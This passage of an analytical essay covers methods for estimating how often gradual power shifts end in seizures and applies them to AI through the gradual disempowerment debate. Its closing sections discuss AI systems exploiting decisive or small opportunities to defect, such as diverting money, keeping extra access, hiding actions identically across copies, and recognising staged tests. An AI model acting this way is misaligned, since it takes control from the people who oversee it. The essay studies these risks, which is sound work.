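| After a lost war | 10 | 6 | 30 | 63% | 25% |
| No lost war | 10 | 30 | 150 | 25% | 6% |
| All | 20 | 36 | 180 | 36% | 10% |

The unweighted seizure rates are all far too high. But with or without the weights, the odds of a seizure are five times as high after a lost war as without one (10/6 against 10/30 in the sample, and 10/30 against 10/150 after weighting). Studying only one quiet shift in five multiplies both odds by five, so their ratio stays the same. A sample chosen by outcome can therefore still show which conditions go with seizures, as long as the researcher drew the quiet cases at random.

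King and Zeng also warn about a mistake that weights don't fix. Suppose a researcher compares every liver cancer patient in a local hospital with a random selection of Americans who don't have liver cancer. The patients are also people who went to a doctor and got the right tests, so the two groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with cancer. Someone who took seizures from a worldwide list of coups and quiet shifts from English-language books about Europe would make the same mistake, so both kinds of case have to come from one list.

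Cutting too many quiet cases is also unwise. Wang (2022), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, proved that when an outcome is rare, the amount of information depends on the number of positive cases (here, seizures), so researchers can drop many of the negative ones (quiet shifts). But Wang also found that cutting the negatives down to the same number as the positives loses information. For 20 seizures, 36 quiet shifts would therefore be better than 20, and 100 would be better still if there were time.

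No sampling design can make up for having only 20 seizures. The statistician Paul Allison explains in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012) that the problem with rare events is usually their small number, however many other cases there are. By his account, 20 events in 1,000 cases is a problem, but 200 in 10,000 may be fine. With 20 seizures, a researcher might be able to test one or two possible causes at once, but not ten.

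### Pick a few cases for close study

A count shows how often seizures happen but not how people carried them out or stopped them, so researchers still have to study a few cases closely. Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing these deliberately, by how they compare with the full set of cases. A typical case helps to show how a known pattern works. A deviant case, such as a shift that had every sign of ending in a seizure but didn't, may reveal a cause nobody had thought of. Researchers can't tell which cases are typical or deviant until they have listed them all, so the count should come first.

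Comparing two cases to learn what caused a seizure is riskier. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, tested eleven rules for choosing the pair. They created artificial data in which a suspected cause, one other factor and random noise determined the outcome. They set the true effect at 1, so they could measure each rule's error. These are the typical errors for some of the rules when choosing from 100 cases.

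| How the researcher chooses the pair | Typical error (true effect = 1) |
|---|---|
| As different as possible in the suspected cause, as alike as possible in the other factor | 0.36 |
| As different as possible in the suspected cause | 0.41 |
| Like the first rule, but also as different as possible in outcome | 1.56 |
| As different as possible in outcome | 12.8 |
| At random | 17.3 |

Random pairs do badly because the estimate divides the difference in outcome by the difference in the suspected cause. Two random cases may hardly differ in the cause, and dividing by a number close to zero turns a little noise into a huge error. A few such pairs can dominate the average, so the exact figures for the worst rules vary a lot between sets of simulations, though the best rule ranked at or near the top in every set.

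Considering the outcome when choosing cases did harm even when it was only one of three criteria. Someone who wants to know whether drift causes seizures should therefore choose two states that differ greatly in how far power had drifted but are otherwise as alike as possible, and should ignore how each one ended. Comparing Rome with Britain because Rome's republic fell and Britain's parliament triumphed is choosing cases by their outcome.

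Even the best rule works less well for a yes-or-no outcome, for which the errors of the better rules roughly doubled. Plümper and colleagues advise researchers to keep a graded outcome if they can. A historian could record whether there was a seizure and also how much power the losing side had left twenty years later. The simulations also assume that the researcher knows which other factor matters and can measure it, but nobody has a list of such factors for the fall of dynasties. The rules are for finding causes, so they don't show how common seizures are.

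### Estimate what the historians left out

A researcher can even use weights to correct a list of famous cases, if they know how likely each kind of case was to become famous. The famous list in the 200-shift example had 10 seizures, each with a 50% chance of fame, and about 3.6 quiet shifts, each with a 2% chance. Multiplying the seizures by 2 and the quiet shifts by 50 gives 20 and 180, so the estimated seizure rate is again 10%. But if the researcher wrongly believed that quiet shifts had a 4% chance of fame, the estimate would be 18%, and if they believed it was 1%, the estimate would be 5%.

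Nobody knows these chances for real history. Lustick noted in 1996 that political scientists had paid virtually no attention to how they chose among the histories they relied on. Historians also probably write more about sudden breaks than gradual shifts. A coup leaves proclamations, trials and memoirs, while a king may gradually stop being consulted without any document mentioning it. Searching lists of offices reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the researcher still needs written evidence of who was in control.

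Researchers can estimate how many cases they have missed by searching two different kinds of source. Suppose that office records for a region include 60 quiet shifts, standard histories include 50, and 20 appear in both. The office records then include 20 of the histories' 50, or 40%. If they also include 40% of all the quiet shifts, there were about 150 in total, and the histories include only a third of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sources tend to include the same striking cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. Two teams that read the same books, like those at Harvard and NYU, can't use this method.

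A researcher who can't estimate the gap can at least show how much it would matter. Suppose a search finds 20 seizures and 80 quiet shifts, and the sources recorded every seizure.

| Share of quiet shifts that the sources recorded | True seizure rate |
|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Half | 11% |
| A quarter | 6% |
| A tenth | 2.4% |

The uncertainty is large, but it may not change the decision. In the earlier example, a safeguard was worth having at any risk above 2%, and it would still be worth having even if nine in ten quiet shifts were missing from the sources.

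Sources can also hide seizures. A ruler who forced out a predecessor has good reason to call it an abdication, and a list of kings records forced and willing abdications in the same way. Some apparently peaceful cases will therefore be seizures, and a researcher who corrects only for unrecorded gradual shifts will underestimate how often such shifts end in seizures.

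## Whether a sample from human history bears on AI

Suppose a fair sample showed that one gradual power shift in ten ended in a seizure. Some people would say this settles little about AI, because every case in the sample was a contest between people. A Frankish mayor couldn't copy himself, and human soldiers can refuse orders. On this view, anyone judging the danger of AI should work out step by step how people might lose control of it, and what could stop each step.

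*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on forecasts of human extinction, supports only half of this view. Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The essay argues that AI has no such set of comparable cases, because neither animal extinctions nor the Industrial Revolution can show whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. But it also argues that reasoning from mechanisms doesn't produce reliable probabilities. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, and few participants changed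 their minds after months of debate.

The essay is about human extinction, which has never happened, whereas people have seized power many times. The essay also treats uniqueness as a matter of degree, so its objection is weaker against a forecast that a president with an AI-run army will stage a coup.

### One event in several classes

A reference class is the group of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. Any event belongs to many such groups, which can lead to different estimates. For example, a smoker who runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner. Philosophers call this ambiguity the reference-class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 description of it.

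Forecasters can't escape the reference class problem by relying on judgement instead of counting cases. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, including the interpretation of probabilities as personal degrees of belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* replies that it isn't really a problem. If people construct probabilities with models, an event has no single true probability, so different classes can give different probabilities without contradiction. That may answer the philosophical puzzle, but someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard still has to choose a number.

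An insurer can use statistics to check which way of grouping drivers predicts best across thousands of policies. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem in this way, but that statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. By this argument, they can't settle which historical cases to compare with the transition to advanced AI, because that transition is an individual case.

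These are some of the classes it could belong to, with the closest count for each.

| The AI transition as | Closest count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A coup | More than 200 successful coups, 1950 to 2010 | A little over 2% per country per year |
| A democracy's slide toward one-person rule | 29 slower slides that began after 1990 | Illegal takeover or major extension of power in 31% |
| A rising power overtaking a ruling one | Graham Allison's 16 rivalries | War in 75% |
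| Delegation to officials, as with the Frankish mayors | None | Unknown |
| Economic displacement, as with the landed aristocracy | None | Unknown |
| Adoption of a major invention | Lists of past inventions | About a 14% chance of transforming society |

The coup rate is based on an assumed average of about 140 countries over the period. The figure for inventions comes from *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023), which collects reference classes for AI more capable than people.

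The results differ partly because the rows count different outcomes, so their average would be meaningless. War between states isn't a seizure of control, and an invention can transform society without anyone losing power. The choice of row also depends on which AI transition the forecaster has in mind. A president who uses AI to escape the courts resembles the leaders in the second row, while a ministry that lets AI systems make its decisions is more like a king who delegates to a powerful deputy. Nobody has counted how often such deputies go on to seize the king's remaining power.

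### Checking a forecast against experience

People who reject every reference class still need a basis for their forecast. If they can say AI differs from past cases in whatever way their argument requires, no past case can be evidence against it. Present AI systems can't be either, if the argument is only about future ones. The forecast then depends entirely on how plausible the story sounds, which was also the original problem with relying on famous seizures.

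Freitas-Groff points out that many arguments about AI are claims about intelligence in general, such as the claim that capable agents tend to gather resources. Humans and other animals are evidence about those claims. The usual objection is that the two sides will just trade rival reference classes, which forecasters call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. Depending on the class, starting estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Forecasters who give more weight to what humans did to other species worry more. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%.

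That second range is much higher, so by this method people are more likely to lose control of a great deal than to die out. But the numbers are rough, and Freitas-Groff warns that they depend on many subjective choices.

One of those choices shows how much a counting rule can matter. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the raw frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction that amounts to adding half a catastrophe and half a safe case to the record. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is

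0.5 / (*n* + 1).

The estimate depends on how many inventions the forecaster thinks would have looked threatening at the time. A list of 9 gives 5%, and a list of 99 gives 0.5%. The record is also selected on the outcome, because nobody could have compiled it if one of those inventions had killed everyone.

Recent work on automated forecasting gives AI systems similar advice. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs them to set a base rate before looking at specifics, because this "keeps a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating". *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that the specifics deserve more weight when an event is relatively unique, though neither instruction specifies how much more.

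A good record on other questions doesn't fully settle which forecasters to trust. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two forecasters who are equally good, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. This is a serious objection to forecasts of very rare events, but it matters less for seizures of power if something like one in ten gradual shifts ends in a seizure.

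History can also test a mechanism even when rates from past cases can't be applied to AI. If someone argues that governments stop listening to citizens once they no longer need their taxes, researchers can compare governments funded by oil with governments funded by taxes. This makes the choice between counting cases and reasoning from mechanisms less stark.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

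Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control to AI step by step, with no takeover event, and that this "gradual disempowerment" could be complete and "effectively irreversible". If they are right, critics of the argument from past seizures should not take comfort in power shifts that ended without a seizure, because a quiet shift to AI could still leave people permanently without control.

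They start by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. Part of the reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that these systems can't run without people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Even a dictator needs human police. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

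AI could remove institutions' dependence on people without anyone planning a takeover. A firm that lets AI systems make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval, so other firms follow. As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces. A state that taxes AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. With an army of machines, there would be no soldiers to refuse an order out of sympathy with a crowd, and AI surveillance might stop the crowd from forming.

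Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people will depend on the state for their living at a time when it no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people have little say in what happens but may be richer than today, so it could look like a success for years. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

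The quiet shifts that critics cite didn't go this far. When Parliament displaced the Crown, power passed from some people to others, and the new rulers still needed taxpayers and soldiers. Even the worst governments of the past depended on people, which limited how long those governments could neglect them.

If we counted only seizures, gradual disempowerment would nonetheless look like a reassuring case. In the earlier example of 200 shifts, 20 ended in a seizure. Suppose another 60 ended in a complete transfer of power without a seizure. The seizure rate is 10%, but the declining side lost everything in 80 of the 200 cases, or 40%. Someone worried about losing control for good needs the 40% figure. Adding more quiet, complete transfers to the list would raise that figure while lowering the seizure rate.

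The thesis is still an argument from mechanisms. The oil states support one part of it, but they have always needed human officials and soldiers, so they are not evidence of what happens when a state needs nobody.

### Whether it needs misaligned AI or a powerful few

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson writes that the convincing versions of the thesis depend on one of two more familiar dangers. Either the AI systems are misaligned and don't pursue what people want, or a small group of people ends up with the power. Davidson guesses that aligned AI leaving all humans powerless is ten times less likely than those two.

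Davidson's economic argument is much like Lukas Finnveden's objection to the aristocracy comparison: people will own the capital, and AI wages may fall to the cost of running the systems. Davidson adds that governments could tax whatever AI systems earn beyond that. Ownership may become very unequal, but some humans would still be in charge.

The political argument is similar. A few dozen people lead the main governments and AI companies. With honest superintelligent advisers, they would see their own loss of power coming, and they are few enough to agree to stop it.

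Kulveit answered that much depends on what "aligned" means. People could lose control even if an AI system did what its developer wants and approves of. A ministry's AI systems would serve the ministry, and the minister might end up approving whatever they proposed. Kulveit thinks the heads of large institutions already serve those institutions more than they direct them. Ownership also protects people less than it seems to, because property rights depend on a state to enforce them.

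One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might see the danger and still accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves their AI systems in charge. Each such deal would put pressure on rivals to do the same. The co-author also expects safer AI systems to perform much worse than less safe ones. If so, competition could drive people to use misaligned systems even after researchers had learned to build aligned ones.

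Davidson then asked why leaders couldn't give the AI systems different goals. The underlying disagreement is about how freely leaders can act when rivals are gaining on them. Historical cases are relevant to this, though none of the leaders in them had honest superintelligent advisers. Davidson also tried to make the best case for the thesis and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, around 20 leading AI companies compete, people come to believe that AI systems deserve a growing share of resources, and few want an AI that tells them what they are losing.

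Even if Davidson is right, most people could still lose their power without a coup or any other seizure. Davidson accepts that markets and cultural change might concentrate power in a small elite that never set out to seize it.

Davidson hopes that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, but this requires them to notice the problems before they lose the means to respond. If the income from AI hides the loss of control, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people may notice too late.

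### Resistance and sudden breaks

Jedlička doubts that people would let this happen without resisting. The English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and Hollywood writers won rules on AI after a strike in 2023. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

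Jedlička expects society to divide. Workers and companies that depend on AI would defend it, while people who had lost jobs or independence to it would resist. Fear of superintelligence could also cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before anyone builds a superintelligence. A transition might therefore look gradual for decades until an uprising interrupts it, seemingly without warning.

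This would make sudden seizures possible in a scenario that seemed to exclude them. A government might use AI systems to crush a revolt and then keep its emergency powers. Or the losing side might move first, as Gustav III did in Sweden and the settlers did in Algiers. Opponents of AI might storm data centres or back a general who promised to switch the systems off.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and automated forces could defeat a revolt, though Jedlička complains that they discuss revolt only in passing. The Luddites fought back when machines threatened their living, but the machines stayed, so their case gives both sides some support. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived and that a failed uprising can entrench the order it attacks.

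The timing of resistance probably matters more than people's willingness to resist. Resistance is most likely to work while armies, power stations and tax offices still need people, but at that stage the losses may seem too small to fight over. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected course after a new technology caused harm, but only those that managed it are still here, so the record may make correction look more likely than it is.

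### What a low seizure rate would imply

A decisive defection opportunity is a moment at which an AI system that turned against its overseers would succeed. A seizure needs such an opportunity and somebody willing to use it. If success is certain once the opportunity exists, the chance of a seizure is

P(opportunity) × P(use it, given the opportunity).

A historical rate measures only the product, and very different situations can give the same rate.

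| | Chance of an opportunity | Chance that people use it | Historical seizure rate | Rate if AI systems would use half their opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities are rare | 10% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Opportunities are common | 100% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The second row may be closer to the truth for many human cases. Charles Martel could probably have taken the Frankish throne, and many modern armies could overpower their governments but don't. Loyalty, habit and fear of failure hold them back. Whether AI systems would have similar restraints depends on how developers train them, and we can't determine that by studying mayors of the palace and generals.

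A low rate of seizures would be good evidence against the claim that slow shifts usually end in one dramatic act, but it wouldn't show that opportunities for seizure are rare. Every completed transfer includes a long period of opportunity, because a side with full control could win a fight against the side that has lost it. Parliament, for example, could have abolished the powerless monarchy in any year of the past century but hasn't wanted to.

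A quiet transfer to AI would put people in the monarch's position. The decisive opportunity would last for as long as the AI systems stayed in control, and human safety would depend on their never wanting to use it. If the chance that they did were 0.5% a year, the chance over 200 years would be 63%. (A steady yearly risk is only an assumption. The risk might fall if the systems' aims proved stable.)

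AI systems might also have many small opportunities to take power instead of one large one. A system that manages a company's purchasing could divert a little money, and one that writes software could leave itself extra access. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that many AI systems seeking small amounts of power could together disempower people, even without coordinating. None of their acts would count as a seizure, so a historical seizure rate of zero would not rule out this outcome. Similarly, the landowners in Beren Millidge's calculation lose their share of the economy without anyone confiscating an estate.

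Small opportunities do give overseers more chances to catch a defection. If they notice 5% of small defections, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one in 60. They would have only a 5% chance of catching a single decisive defection, and no second try. But the 95% figure holds only if each defection is caught or missed independently of the others. If all 60 systems were copies of the same model and hid their actions in the same way, the overseers might miss every one.

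Catching a defection helps only if people can still act on it. A bank that can't operate without its AI systems may discover that they have diverted money and keep them running anyway.

### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

People might also hand over power on purpose. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the report said that some people at the AI company Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions.

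Other AI leaders objected. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). According to The Straits Times, Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

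The dispute shows that voluntary transfer is an actual proposal, although none of these leaders endorsed it. Davidson has openly defended a version of it, provided the AI is aligned. If people handed over power by agreement, a historian would record a completed transfer without a seizure, whatever the consequences.

Castro points to a distinction in Amodei's reply between AI that governs people and AI that does more of their work and makes more of their decisions. Nearly everyone in the dispute rejected the first, while the second is well under way. Anthropic said its AI, Claude, already wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. A gradual shift would come through the second, so leaders could sincerely reject rule by AI and still preside over a move toward it.

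### Starting from a historical rate

A forecaster could still use history by starting with a base rate and adjusting it for how the new case differs. Freitas-Groff recommends making those adjustments in odds.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating whether a president who is steadily gaining control, with the help of AI, will complete the process with a decisive seizure. The slides that began after 1990 suggest a probability of about 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The forecaster learns that the army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI systems, and judges that this would be three times as likely in a country heading for a seizure as in one that wasn't. The odds rise to 9 to 7, or 56%. The forecaster then learns that no single person commands more than a small part of those systems. If that is half as likely in a country heading for a seizure as in one that isn't, the odds fall to 9 to 14, or 39%.

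The multipliers are judgements, and nobody has measured them for AI. The choice of starting class matters at least as much. The same two adjustments would have raised a 10% base rate to 14%, and the 75% rate from Allison's rivalries to 82%. A forecaster should therefore publish results from several classes and explain why one fits best. Adjustments also need to be independent, since multiplying once for an automated army and again for automated police may count a single policy twice.

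The safest approach is to forecast a seizure of power and a quiet but complete transfer separately, because the same fact can make one more likely and the other less likely.

| What the forecaster learns | Chance of a seizure | Chance of a quiet, complete transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Armies and police replace people with AI systems | Up | Up |
| No person or AI system controls enough force to act alone | Down | Little change |
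| Institutions regularly practise running without their AI systems | Down | Down |
| Organised resistance to AI grows | Up | Down |
| AI systems gain authority steadily and nobody objects | Down | Up |
| Developers catch AI systems exploiting small opportunities | Up | Up, unless they fix the cause |

These directions are only tendencies. For example, resistance might persuade a government to slow down before anyone used force, which would lower both risks.

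Years of good behaviour by AI systems that have no chance of seizing power should hardly change either forecast. A system that passed up an opportunity it believed was real would be much better evidence. Developers can try to stage such opportunities safely, but a capable system may recognise the test.
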